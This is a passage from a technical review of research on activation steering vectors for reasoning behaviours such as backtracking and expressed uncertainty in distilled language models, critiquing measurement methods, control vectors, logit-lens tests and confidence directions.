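A share changes when the behaviour becomes more or less frequent, but also when the rest of the trace gets longer or shorter. If $n$ and $N$ are the counts before steering and $n'$ and $N'$ the counts after it, then

$$\frac{s'}{s} = \frac{n'/n}{N'/N}$$

In the negatively steered card problem, adding-knowledge segments fell to 40% of their original number and total segments to 38%, so the adding-knowledge share rose slightly. In the positively steered one, adding-knowledge segments increased by a factor of 1.6 while total segments fell to 62%, so the share grew by a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, more than a third of that apparent growth comes from the smaller total.

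The unsteered comparison between distilled and ordinary models has the same problem. Sentences that added knowledge made up 15% of the distilled models' sentences and 24% of the ordinary models'. But given the average response lengths, the distilled models wrote more of them per response, about 4.1 compared with 3.5.

A vector could even raise a behaviour's share without producing more of it. Suppose a trace has 40 sentences, two of which are backtracking. If steering removes 20 sentences of deduction and nothing else, the share of backtracking doubles from 5% to 10%. Readers could spot such a case from a chart of all six shares for every vector, together with the length of the traces, but Venhoff and colleagues instead show one group of bars per behaviour.

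The limit of 1,000 tokens makes the shares harder to compare. If negative steering makes the model brief, its trace may be complete, while the unsteered trace breaks off in the middle. The comparison is then between a whole short solution and the opening of a long one. In the card problem, the missing part of the unsteered trace would probably be mostly arithmetic, which would lower the share of adding knowledge. (Both truncated outputs are only around 500 tokens long, so the printed versions either had a lower limit or leave out some text.)

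The limit could also distort the result for backtracking, because a model usually has to spend some time on an approach before abandoning it. If steering only made the model abandon approaches sooner, the first 1,000 tokens would contain more backtracking even if the complete trace did not.

Any consistent labelling errors by GPT-4o affect both the vectors and the test of them. The study also doesn't report how accurate the steered models' answers are, so a model that switched approach in every other sentence and never reached an answer would count as a success for the backtracking vector.

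*ChainSearch* (2026) tested steering on a synthetic arithmetic task in which the model can write BACK to return to an earlier state. Steering changed how often the model used BACK and how much it wrote, but did not consistently improve its final answers. Steering at more positions changed the outcome on more of the 512 test problems, mostly for the worse.

As an alternative to shares, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) counts backtracking, self-verification and strategy switching per 1,000 generated tokens, separately for correct and incorrect traces. This rate doesn't depend on how a judge divides the remaining text into segments, and separating the traces shows whether a behaviour is associated with correct answers. But the rate still depends on trace length, so it should be reported with the raw count.

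### Later tests of backtracking

Backtracking has far more support from later work than any of the other three behaviours. Ward and colleagues, including Venhoff and Nanda, increased it again in Llama-8B, measured by counting keywords.

Zhuang and colleagues, who had no part in the original study, steered the distilled Qwen-1.5B in the opposite direction, away from reflection. They tested it on 500 mathematics problems, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. The average number of reflection keywords per response fell by 73%, from 39.1 to 10.7. Responses also shrank from 1,547 to 1,008 words, but keywords per 1,000 words still fell by 58%, from 25.3 to 10.6, so most of the decrease remains after allowing for length. Asking the model to reflect less reduced the keyword count only to 24.3.

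The same vector also reduced reflection keywords in two other models with 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture, from 76.9 to 39.8 in one and from 35.1 to 14.5 in the other. But Zhuang and colleagues computed the vector from reflection and changes of approach together, so the result doesn't isolate backtracking.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent repetition, using the original method as a baseline for a new one. The researchers took 200 partly written responses to AIME problems and 200 to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The model continued each response for 512 tokens with steering and 512 without.

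Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) then compared the two continuations. Steering counted as successful if at least two judges found more of the intended behaviour in the steered text. Because both continuations have the same maximum length, this test avoids most of the problems with shares.

The table gives the success rates for the distilled Llama-8B, with AIME before GPQA. Keyword boosting makes words associated with the behaviour more likely. The last column shows the new method, which steers with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder.

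| Behaviour | Keyword boosting | Original method | Autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 30% / 29% | 67% / 61% | 69% / 78% |
| Multi-perspective verification | 27% / 39% | 48% / 52% | 76% / 93% |
| Hypothesis reasoning | 32% / 56% | 34% / 51% | 41% / 70% |

If steering had no effect on a behaviour, the steered text should contain more of it about as often as it contains less. Ties count as failures, so if $\tau$ is the share of ties, the success rate expected by chance is

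$$\frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

This can't exceed 50%. For backtracking, the original method scored above that ceiling on both sets of problems, and about twice as high as keyword boosting. In Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model not distilled by DeepSeek, the method succeeded in 55% of AIME cases and 80% of GPQA cases.

The results don't depend on GPT-4o either. When Fang and colleagues left it out and required the other two judges to agree, the backtracking rates in Llama-8B were still 62% and 59%, give or take 6 to 7 percentage points. In a separate check, people agreed with the judges on 83% of backtracking cases.

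The test has two weaknesses. The judges could see from the prompt which text came from the intervention, which may have biased them toward seeing an effect. Fang and colleagues also define backtracking as either finding and trying to correct an earlier mistake or returning to an earlier step, so fixing a sum counts even if the approach stays the same. Still, separate groups have raised and lowered closely related behaviours, using different measures.

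### Later tests of uncertainty estimation

No later study appears to have repeated the original test for uncertainty, but several have steered something similar. Cheng and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence on a scale of 0 to 9, and used a confidence direction to change the rating. In the distilled Qwen-32B, subtracting the direction lowered the rating by 5.2 points, while adding it raised it by 0.9. A model that already rates its confidence at 8 has little room to go up, which may explain much of the difference.

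Cheng and colleagues also had models rewrite their answer proposals under steering. Subtracting the direction made the new sentences more hesitant or led the model to abandon the proposal. Adding it usually led the model to repeat the proposal or word it more confidently. This comes closer to uncertainty estimation as Venhoff and colleagues define it, but Cheng and colleagues judged the wording by reading examples and did not count uncertain sentences.

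Two other projects found related effects by steering along different directions. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* used vectors found without labels to make responses more confident. In *U-Space* (2026), steering the model along a direction for ambiguity during reasoning made it less confident in the part of the trace under test.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that researchers can steer expressed uncertainty. They provide less evidence about the vectors in the original study, which came from sentences such as "Hmm, let's see" in ordinary reasoning. A model may write such a sentence out of habit and still report high confidence when asked.

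### Later tests of example testing and adding knowledge

No direct retest of example testing is known as of November 2026. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling language models, briefly surveys steering for reasoning and credits only the original study with a direction for generating examples.

Two of the behaviours tested by Fang and colleagues overlap with example testing. Multi-perspective verification means checking a conclusion with another method or by looking at specific cases. Hypothesis reasoning means making an assumption or posing a "what if" scenario. Trying 6 to check a claim about even numbers would be example testing and could also count as verification, whereas solving an equation a second way would count only as verification.

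The original method worked less well on these two behaviours than on backtracking. In Llama-8B, its success rates for verification were 48% and 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance if there were no ties. The rates could still reflect a real effect, because chance would give only 30% if 40% of cases were ties, but Fang and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred. For verification, the vector worked better than keyword boosting. For hypothesis reasoning, the two methods were about equal on AIME, and keyword boosting was slightly better on GPQA.

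Steering with the autoencoder feature increased verification in 76% and 93% of cases, so the model can verify more when steered in a suitable direction. The weaker result is therefore more likely to come from the difference-of-means vector than from a limit of the model. Fang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the labels, arguing that it is hard to collect examples that contain only one behaviour. The same problem could affect example testing, since sentences that test an example often express doubt too.

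A small test of negative steering also used an autoencoder feature instead of the original kind of vector. Subtracting the verification feature throughout Llama-8B's responses to AIME 2024 reduced verification from 13 to 9 occurrences per response, a 31% drop. The responses also shrank from about 14,000 to 12,000 tokens, so the rate per 1,000 tokens fell by only about 19%.

Adding knowledge has even less support, because Fang and colleagues did not test it or anything close to it. The nearest follow-up is *Base Models Know How to Reason*, in which members of the original team trained vectors for new categories. For Llama-8B, these include recalling facts and recalling formulas. But they evaluated the vectors together, by how much of the performance gap between a base model and its reasoning counterpart the vectors closed. For models trained by distillation, the vectors closed only 11% of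 the gap.

That figure doesn't show whether a vector for recalling facts makes a model recall more of them. Researchers could test this directly, and fairly easily, by giving the model factual questions, counting the facts it brings in and checking whether they are true. So far, the evidence that steering adds knowledge comes only from the original 50 tasks and the card problem.

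## Checking that a direction does what its label says

A steering vector can make a model backtrack more without being a direction for backtracking. Any large disturbance might make the model hesitate, or the vector might only make the word "wait" more likely. Even a vector that causes changes of approach may have little to do with why the unsteered model makes them. Ward and colleagues examined all three possibilities in the distilled Llama-8B.

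### Control vectors

Ward and colleagues compared their backtracking vector with five other interventions.

| Intervention | What it adds to the activation | What an equally large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | the mean activation | moving towards a typical activation is enough |
| Noise | random Gaussian numbers | any disturbance is enough |
| Self-amplification | a multiple of the activation itself | size matters, not direction |
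| Deduction vector | the difference of means for deduction | any vector from labelled reasoning is enough |
| Initializing vector | the difference of means for initializing | the same |

Self-amplification is less simple than it looks. Each layer normalises its input, so multiplying the activation $x$ by $1+\alpha$ leaves the next layer's output $f$ unchanged. The new sum is

$$(1+\alpha)x + f = (1+\alpha)\left(x + \frac{f}{1+\alpha}\right)$$

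In effect, this control turns down the next layer's contribution without adding a new direction.

The backtracking vector raised the share of output words that were "wait" far more than any of the five controls. Noise also raised it, though Ward, Lin and colleagues describe the effect as small in a forum post about the work. From reading examples, they had the impression that the noisy text stayed coherent and contained more backtracking.

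The noise probably doesn't work by accidentally pointing in the backtracking direction. In Llama-8B's 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in magnitude, and equally likely to be positive or negative.

A more plausible explanation is that noise pushes the text slightly off course and the model reacts. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered ordinary chat models towards topics unrelated to the question. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer, with phrases like "wait, that's not right", in 7.4% of steered responses and in none of 7,892 unsteered ones. When they gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, which means much of the reaction is to the text itself.

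The smaller chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses. The distilled Llama-8B may react more readily because its training traces are full of "wait", but this is a guess.

For other traits, random disturbances seem to matter less. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a vector of similar length at right angles to the steering vector barely changes the target trait. It estimates that 86% to 94% of a random disturbance falls in directions that don't affect the output, while the rest has scattered effects that mostly cancel. Backtracking may be an exception because it is a natural response to text that has gone wrong.

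Part of the backtracking vector's effect could therefore come from disturbance alone. But Venhoff and colleagues found that subtracting the vector (negative steering) reduces backtracking, which a disturbance that makes the model hesitate can't explain.

The five controls leave some gaps. Ward and colleagues don't say whether the added vectors had equal lengths, so a weaker effect could be due to a shorter vector. None of the controls is a vector for uncertainty estimation, which GPT-4o sometimes confuses with backtracking. The controls also don't account for position in the trace, which the backtracking vector may partly encode.

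Cheng and colleagues controlled for position when they tested their confidence direction. They divided answer proposals into four groups by position and took equal numbers of high- and low-confidence cases from each. This removed an average of 83% of the difference in position between the two sets, but the direction computed from the balanced sets kept 89% of the original's effect on the probability of a backtracking word. The same procedure would work for backtracking sentences.

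In *Base Models Know How to Reason*, Venhoff and colleagues steered base models towards the behaviour of two reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and closed about 77% of the gap in accuracy. They also ran two controls with vectors of the same length. Steering with a randomly chosen category's vector closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, and steering with random directions lowered accuracy below that of the unsteered base model. The choice of direction clearly mattered for accuracy, but they did not measure how often each behaviour occurred.

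Control results from one model may not hold in another. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that a Llama model responded selectively to the steering vector for its task, while a Qwen model also responded to several other structured vectors of the same size. Ward and colleagues ran their controls only on Llama-8B, so the two Qwen models in the original study need their own.

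### The logit-lens test

The logit lens multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Entry $i$ of the result, $(W_U v)_i$, shows how much the vector $v$ directly raises the logit of token $i$. Ward and colleagues averaged these entries over the set $B$ of all tokens containing "wait" or "but":

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} (W_U v)_i$$

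A large positive score would mean that the vector points towards words such as "wait". The most effective vector, computed at layer 10 from the base model's activations, had no significant positive score, so it doesn't work by directly promoting "wait". The less effective vectors from later layers did have significant positive scores.

The score leaves out the direction's effect on other tokens. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the keywords' average matters only relative to other tokens. A direction with a score of 0 would still favour "wait" if most other tokens had an entry of −1. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would fix this.

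A low score also leaves open what the later layers do with the vector. If $\Delta(v)$ is the resulting change in their combined output, then, ignoring the final normalisation, the total change in the logits is

$$W_U\big(v + \Delta(v)\big)$$

The logit lens measures only $W_U v$. Since the layer-10 vector made "wait" more common, its effect must come mostly through $\Delta(v)$. The later layers might cause a real change of approach that happens to begin with "wait", or they might just produce the word.

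Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, found evidence that the distilled Qwen-7B can produce "Wait" by reflex. They used about 229,000 learned features to approximate how distillation had changed the feed-forward parts of the network. In one trace, the model correctly concludes that the sum is 70, yet the most likely next word is "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction mainly to features that promote hesitation words and features that respond to the prompt's formatting. They found no features for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty, and no meaningful contribution from the token "70".

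What distillation added seems to trigger "Wait" without checking anything itself. The method can't rule out that the parts inherited from the base model do some checking.

Similarly, Troitskii and colleagues suspect that the features that made Llama-8B repeat "wait" over and over may contribute to the word itself without triggering any particular kind of reasoning.

The logit-lens result also may not hold for the original steering vectors, because Ward and colleagues took their activations from before the backtracking, while Venhoff and colleagues mostly used tokens inside the backtracking segment, which often include "Wait". Venhoff and colleagues compared their vectors with input word embeddings, but a vector can resemble a word's output embedding without resembling its input embedding.

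Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a vector can steer backtracking equally well whether or not it promotes words associated with backtracking. When they applied the logit lens to the direction computed from final and earlier answer proposals, its negative side favoured words like "However" and "But", in English or Chinese. The confidence direction instead favoured words about quality. In Olmo 3 32B, these were "flawless" and "perfected" on one side and "questionable" and "controversial" on the other, and the distilled Qwen-32B gave similar concepts in several languages. Yet both directions changed the probability of backtracking by similar amounts.

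A more direct test would be to block "wait", "but" and similar words during steering. If the model still abandoned its approach more often, the vector would affect more than word choice.

### Using the direction as a detector

If a direction represents backtracking, activations should lie further along it when the model is backtracking or about to. Ward and colleagues tested this on unsteered text. For each token $t$, they subtracted the mean activation $m$ and projected the result onto the unit vector $r$:

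$$p_t = (x_t - m)\cdot r$$

The projection was positive throughout much of the text. It was high in some places where the model didn't backtrack, and low in some where it did. The example printed in the paper is a problem about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, with every token that has a positive projection marked in green.

These observations are weaker evidence against the direction than they seem. Subtracting the mean makes the average projection zero, so one would expect roughly half the tokens to be green for any direction. Backtracking is also so rare that even a good detector would give many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backtracking sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 2% of sentences are backtracking, only about 16% of its alarms are correct:

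$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.16$$

The backtracking vector comes from tokens in the sentence before the model backtracks, so the projection onto it should be high in that sentence and not necessarily at "wait". Ward and colleagues describe case studies but don't give a detection score, which would show how much better than chance the projection is at detecting backtracking.

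There is also a mathematical reason why a difference of means can be a poor detector. If both groups of activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear detector is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean activations with and without the behaviour. This gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, which the difference of means doesn't do.

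Suppose the mean backtracking activation and the mean of other activations differ by 1 along each of two independent axes, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first axis and 4 along the second. If the steering vector is the difference between the means, a random backtracking activation scores higher along it than a random other activation 64% of the time. The best detector scores the backtracking activation higher 92% of the time. So a classifier trained on the activations might detect backtracking well even if the steering vector doesn't.

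The direction that best detects a behaviour isn't necessarily the one that best steers it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment on making models more truthful, in which the difference of means steered clearly better than the direction a classifier had learned.

A direction can detect a concept well and still steer the model away from it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied vectors for individual attention heads in three models. Some vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, but adding them consistently suppressed the concept. Reversing the sign of such vectors improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

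Still, vectors that detect a behavior well usually steer it well too. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that how well a vector separates the two groups strongly predicts how well it steers, across several model families. But this is a correlation, and it's unclear whether the models use the separation or it is just a geometric property of the activations. If Ward and colleagues' vector is a poor detector, it is an exception to this pattern.

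### Why a sufficient cause need not be the usual one

Ward and colleagues suggest that their direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. This would explain why steering with it works at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a reasoning model backtracks whenever the sum of three independent, normally distributed signals exceeds 4. The signals have mean zero and standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, so their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 + 1 + 4} \approx 2.29$. The table shows what happens when researchers change only the first signal.

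| Change to the first signal | Positions with backtracking |
|---|---|
| none | 4.0% |
| add 0.5 | 6.3% |
| add 4 | 50% |
| set to zero | 3.7% |

Adding 0.5, the signal's normal variation, does little, but adding 4 causes backtracking half the time. The signal is a poor detector, since its correlation with the sum is only 0.22, and removing it hardly reduces backtracking. Pushing the signal far beyond its usual range is therefore enough to cause backtracking, but the signal is rarely the cause in unsteered text.

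Shih and colleagues compared steering with the model's natural activations in two simpler tasks, changing verbs from present to past and translating English into Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations when it was and wasn't set up to do the task. Scaled down to the length of that difference, the vectors had almost no effect. Researchers could calculate the same ratio for backtracking by dividing the length of the added vector by the length of the original difference of means.

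Cheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the distilled Qwen-32B. Their confidence direction can steer backtracking, and in unsteered text the projection onto it correlated with the probability of a backtracking word, but not with whether the model kept its answer or went on reasoning. In the other two models, both trained partly with reinforcement learning, the correlation with keeping the answer was 0.49 and 0.64. Cheng and colleagues point out that models sometimes settle on an answer out of resignation, after writing about how long they have spent. High confidence may therefore be sufficient to make a model stop, but not necessary.

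Testing whether a direction is necessary requires removing it. Ward and colleagues added their vector but did not report removing it. Hu and colleagues tested removal in the distilled Qwen-7B, but with a group of 5,623 features instead of one direction. In their approximation of the model, removing the group cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Adding the same features to a version without the distilled feed-forward changes brought "wait" back to 5.5. Changing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

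This shows that the group is necessary and sufficient for frequent use of "wait". Hu and colleagues chose most of the features because they promote hesitation words, so the result is less informative about changes of approach.

### A vector from the base model

Ward and colleagues also ran the distilled model's traces through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a vector from those activations. Its cosine similarity with the distilled model's vector was about 0.74, and it steered the distilled model about as well. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. This supports the logit-lens result, because a vector that directly promoted "wait" should do so in both models.

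Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that the distilled model has learned to use for backtracking. They don't know what it is, and their attempts to test whether it is uncertainty were inconclusive. Venhoff and colleagues later found that distillation adds new mechanisms. The two findings are compatible, because distillation could add a mechanism that responds to a representation the base model already had.

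### The other three behaviours

Venhoff and colleagues compared steered text with unsteered text for all four behaviours, but not with text steered by noise or other control vectors. Adding and subtracting each vector is a partial control when the two have opposite effects. This control is uncertain for the "adding knowledge" behaviour, because subtracting its vector barely reduced the behaviour's share in the card problem.

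Noise is a particular concern for uncertainty estimation, because odd text in a model's own output may well lead it to express doubt. Cheng and colleagues applied their position control to their own confidence direction but not to the original uncertainty vector. For the adding-knowledge direction, a noise control would show whether any disturbance can cause mistakes like the one in the card problem.

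The logit-lens test would be straightforward for uncertainty, where we could check for words like "maybe" and "perhaps", and for example-testing, where we could check for "suppose" and "example". Adding knowledge has no such obvious words. Detection and ablation tests are possible for all three, using labels like the ones that produced the vectors.

The easiest check not yet done is to measure how much each of the four vectors changes the other three behaviours as well as its own. This requires no new traces, because GPT-4o has already labelled every behaviour in the text steered by each vector. If the example-testing vector raised uncertainty as much as it raised example testing, its label would be too narrow.

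## Whether backtracking and uncertainty have separate directions

If the uncertainty vector also makes a model backtrack, "uncertainty" and "backtracking" may be two labels for the same thing. Venhoff and colleagues compared the directions of their vectors. Most pairs had little similarity, but the vectors for backtracking and uncertainty estimation were moderately aligned in both models they show. They had expected some overlap because models often express doubt before changing approach, and they still concluded that the two are "fundamentally different mechanisms".

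### What cosine similarity can show

The cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Rescaling gives all the steering vectors at a layer the same length, so if the backtracking and uncertainty vectors have a similarity of 0.5, adding the backtracking vector also adds half of the uncertainty vector.

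The paper shows the similarities as colours on a heat map and describes them only as low or moderate. A similarity of 0.1 would look low on a heat map but is far above chance. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that random directions in thousands of dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.05. Even two measurements of the same behaviour can have a similarity below 1. Yan and colleagues computed their reflection direction in Llama-8B once from keyword labels and once from an LLM judge's labels, and the two versions had an average similarity of 0.81.

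Noise in the vectors also lowers the similarity between them. Suppose the researchers split their traces in half at random, and the backtracking vectors from the two halves have a similarity of only 0.6, as do the uncertainty vectors. If the backtracking vector from one half and the uncertainty vector from the other have a similarity of 0.4, the estimate for noise-free vectors is

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.6}} \approx 0.67$$

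The correction could matter here because backtracking is rare, so its average comes from few sentences. Venhoff and colleagues don't report such a split.

The comparison also excludes example testing, although it is one of the four steered behaviours. The heat maps cover backtracking, uncertainty estimation, adding knowledge, initializing and deduction. Example testing could well overlap with uncertainty, since all three example-testing segments in the labelled map riddle end with an objection to the example, such as "but that doesn't fit perfectly".

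Even knowing the exact similarity between two directions wouldn't settle whether the behaviours share a mechanism. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) write in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that "Geometric separability alone does not imply functional independence". In Qwen3-30B, they found that the directions for agreeing with a user's false claim and agreeing with a true one had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. The steering study compared directions at only one layer per behaviour, so its result could be different at another depth.

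Venhoff and colleagues instead base their conclusion on the steering results. Those results show that each vector changes its target behaviour, but this would also happen if both vectors acted on the same mechanism. The conclusion would need evidence that the uncertainty vector doesn't change backtracking and vice versa, and they don't report how either vector affects the other behaviour.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

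Later studies connect backtracking with "uncertainty" or "confidence", but they measure different things. Venhoff and colleagues' "uncertainty" label covers what the model writes, such as "Hmm, let's see". Other researchers ask the model to rate its confidence, or calculate how spread out its next-token probabilities are.

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) distinguishes the uncertainty a model expresses in words from the uncertainty in its token probabilities and from disagreement between its repeated answers. Researchers can steer how much uncertainty the model expresses in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that amplifying 20 uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B, which DeepSeek did not distil, made the model's answers sound less certain. The effect grew with the strength of the intervention on questions about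 improbable things, but levelled off immediately on questions about probable things.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence, and later to decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one of the other kind (0.5 is chance). On average, the ratings' AUROC was 0.16 higher for predicting the model's decision than for predicting whether the answer was correct. The probabilities the model gave to the answer tokens predicted both about equally well.

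A high rating therefore seems to reflect the model's readiness to stand by an answer as well as its evidence for the answer. That readiness is close to the opposite of being about to backtrack, so ratings and backtracking are likely to be related. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports a causal link between confidence and a similar decision, whether to decline to answer. Steering a model's confidence changed how often it declined. Shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in how the model acted on its confidence accounted for 26%.

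Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities $p_v$ are:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy can be high even when the model isn't uncertain about its reasoning. If it is equally likely to continue with "So" or "Thus", the entropy is 0.69, although both words lead to the same conclusion. The entropy is also 0.69 if the model is equally likely to write "So" or "Wait". In that case, the entropy is high because the model might backtrack, so it doesn't explain why the model might do so.

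### Reflection, correctness and entropy

Yan and colleagues argue that uncertainty triggers reflection, so activations along the reflection direction should help predict whether the model's answer is right. They recorded activations at the token that ends the reasoning trace and projected them onto the reflection direction at every layer, separately for the attention and feed-forward parts. This gives 64 numbers per trace in Llama-8B and 96 in Qwen-14B. They trained a logistic regression classifier on these numbers using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The baseline was the same kind of classifier trained on the final layer's activation at the last token.

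| Model | AUROC, reflection direction | AUROC, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 0.772 | 0.736 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.564 | 0.555 |

The gain is large in Qwen-14B but small in Llama-8B, where the gap of 0.036 could be due to chance. Llama-8B gets about 130 of the 1,319 test questions wrong, so each of its scores has a standard error of roughly 0.02. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek did not distil, neither classifier does much better than guessing.

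The result is also hard to interpret because the baseline uses one layer while the reflection classifier uses all of them. The gain might come from the extra layers and have little to do with the reflection direction. Projecting the activations onto random directions at the same 64 or 96 places would test this.

The timing is another problem because the model has finished reflecting by the end of the trace, and the projections may partly measure how much it reflected. Because harder questions lead to more reflection and more wrong answers, the projections would then predict mistakes even if uncertainty had not triggered the reflection.

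Yan and colleagues measured entropy at the right moment, in the steps just before reflection. They compared 16,582 of these steps with 33,874 others, all from Llama-8B on GSM8K. Average token entropy was 0.734 before reflection and 0.599 otherwise, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. If both groups were normally distributed, a random step before reflection would have higher entropy than a random other step about 61% of the time. Using each step's highest token entropy instead of its average raises this to about 64%.

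These differences are real but modest, and question difficulty could also explain part of them. In Llama-8B's GSM8K traces, reflection made up 25.8% of the steps on easy questions and 37.5% on hard ones. If hard questions also have higher entropy throughout, entropy would be higher before reflection even if it had no influence on when the model reflects. Comparing steps within the same trace would control for question difficulty.

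Neither test isolates backtracking. The keywords include "alternatively" along with "wait" and "double-check", so the reflection direction mixes changes of approach with doubt and checking. The LLM judge's labels don't separate them either, because its prompt defines all three as reflection. Both tests therefore link uncertainty to a category that already includes expressions of uncertainty.

### A confidence direction that also controls backtracking

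Cheng and colleagues kept the two things apart by computing one direction from confidence ratings and another from whether the model committed to an answer. The commitment direction is the difference between final and earlier answer proposals, and the confidence direction comes from the 0-to-9 ratings they asked for after each proposal. They did not let the model pick a digit, but calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of all ten:

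$$r = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k$$

If a model puts 60% probability on 8 and 40% on 9, the rating is 8.4. The direction was computed from 100 proposals above the median rating and 100 below it.

The result hardly depended on the question set or the rating format. Repeating the procedure on five sets of questions, three in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge, gave five directions with pairwise similarities of at least 0.85. Asking for a rating from 1 to 100, or for "low", "medium" or "high", produced almost the same ranking of the proposals.

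They then steered with both directions at 500 proposals, half of them final and half earlier. The table shows the results for the distilled Qwen-32B. Each number is the distance between the effects of adding and subtracting the direction. The last two rows are controls. The first is a confidence direction computed from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions in the trace, and the second is a direction computed from proposals with a high or low probability of a backtracking word.

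| Direction | Probability of a backtracking word | Confidence rating (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 0.814 | 0.563 |
| Confidence | 0.744 | 6.089 |
| Confidence, balanced by position | 0.695 | 6.134 |
| Backtracking-word probability | 0.945 | 1.079 |

The confidence direction changes backtracking almost as much as the commitment direction does, but the commitment direction barely changes the rating. The same happened in Olmo 3 32B and Qwen 3 32B, where the commitment direction moved the rating by 1.1 and 1.2 points and the confidence direction moved it by 4.7 and 4.3. The backtracking-word control did not move the rating strongly, so the rating is not just a measure of how likely "Wait" is.

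The choice of layer doesn't explain this result either, because Cheng and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each direction and each task. The upper limit of the rating scale also doesn't explain it, because the commitment direction moved even low ratings by less than a point on average.

The two directions are almost at right angles, even though they have similar effects on backtracking. Across the ten layers around the one where the confidence direction best steers backtracking, their similarity averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122 in any of the three models. So a low similarity between the vectors from Venhoff and colleagues wouldn't show that the behaviours are independent.

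The effect also extends beyond the next word. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering the distilled Qwen-32B after an earlier proposal, adding the confidence direction led to 4.4 fewer further proposals on average, and subtracting it led to 3.3 more. The steering also changed the length of the traces.

Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with the confidence direction to inserting confident sentences. They took earlier proposals that the distilled Qwen-32B had followed with a backtracking word, where the probability of such a word was about 83%. Replacing the proposal with a confident sentence lowered that probability by 6 percentage points, and adding a confident sentence after the proposal lowered it by 31. Steering at the last token of the original proposal lowered it by 71. So most of the effect of the confidence direction doesn't require the model to write anything confident.

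At final proposals, where a backtracking word had a probability of about 14%, replacing the proposal with a hedged sentence raised that probability by 32.5 percentage points, compared with 29.5 points for subtracting the confidence direction at half strength. An uncertain sentence can therefore make a model more likely to backtrack simply by appearing in its trace.

However, Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between the entropy of a proposal sentence and whether the proposal was final. Yan and colleagues looked at all kinds of steps, so the two findings don't conflict, but the link with entropy doesn't hold everywhere. The ratings are also weak predictors. In the distilled Qwen-32B, their correlation with committing to an answer was 0.17. The highest possible value was 0.66, because commitment is a yes-or-no variable.

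### Confidence vectors from a sparse autoencoder

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* reports a related effect in the distilled Qwen-1.5B. Zhang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 components on activations at the breaks between steps, without behaviour labels. To find the components related to confidence, they optimised a weight for each one to minimise next-token entropy when the weighted components were added to the activations. They then used the highest-weighted components as confidence vectors for steering.

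On AIME 2025, this cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. The autoencoder's own reflection vector reduced reflection less, leaving 58.6 steps even at the strongest setting tested. The confidence vector also worked on GPQA, whose questions are unlike the mathematics problems used to find the vector. Steering in one direction lowered reflection from 53.2 to 37.3 steps and backtracking from 11.8 to 6.9, while steering in the other direction raised them to 61.4 and 16.2.

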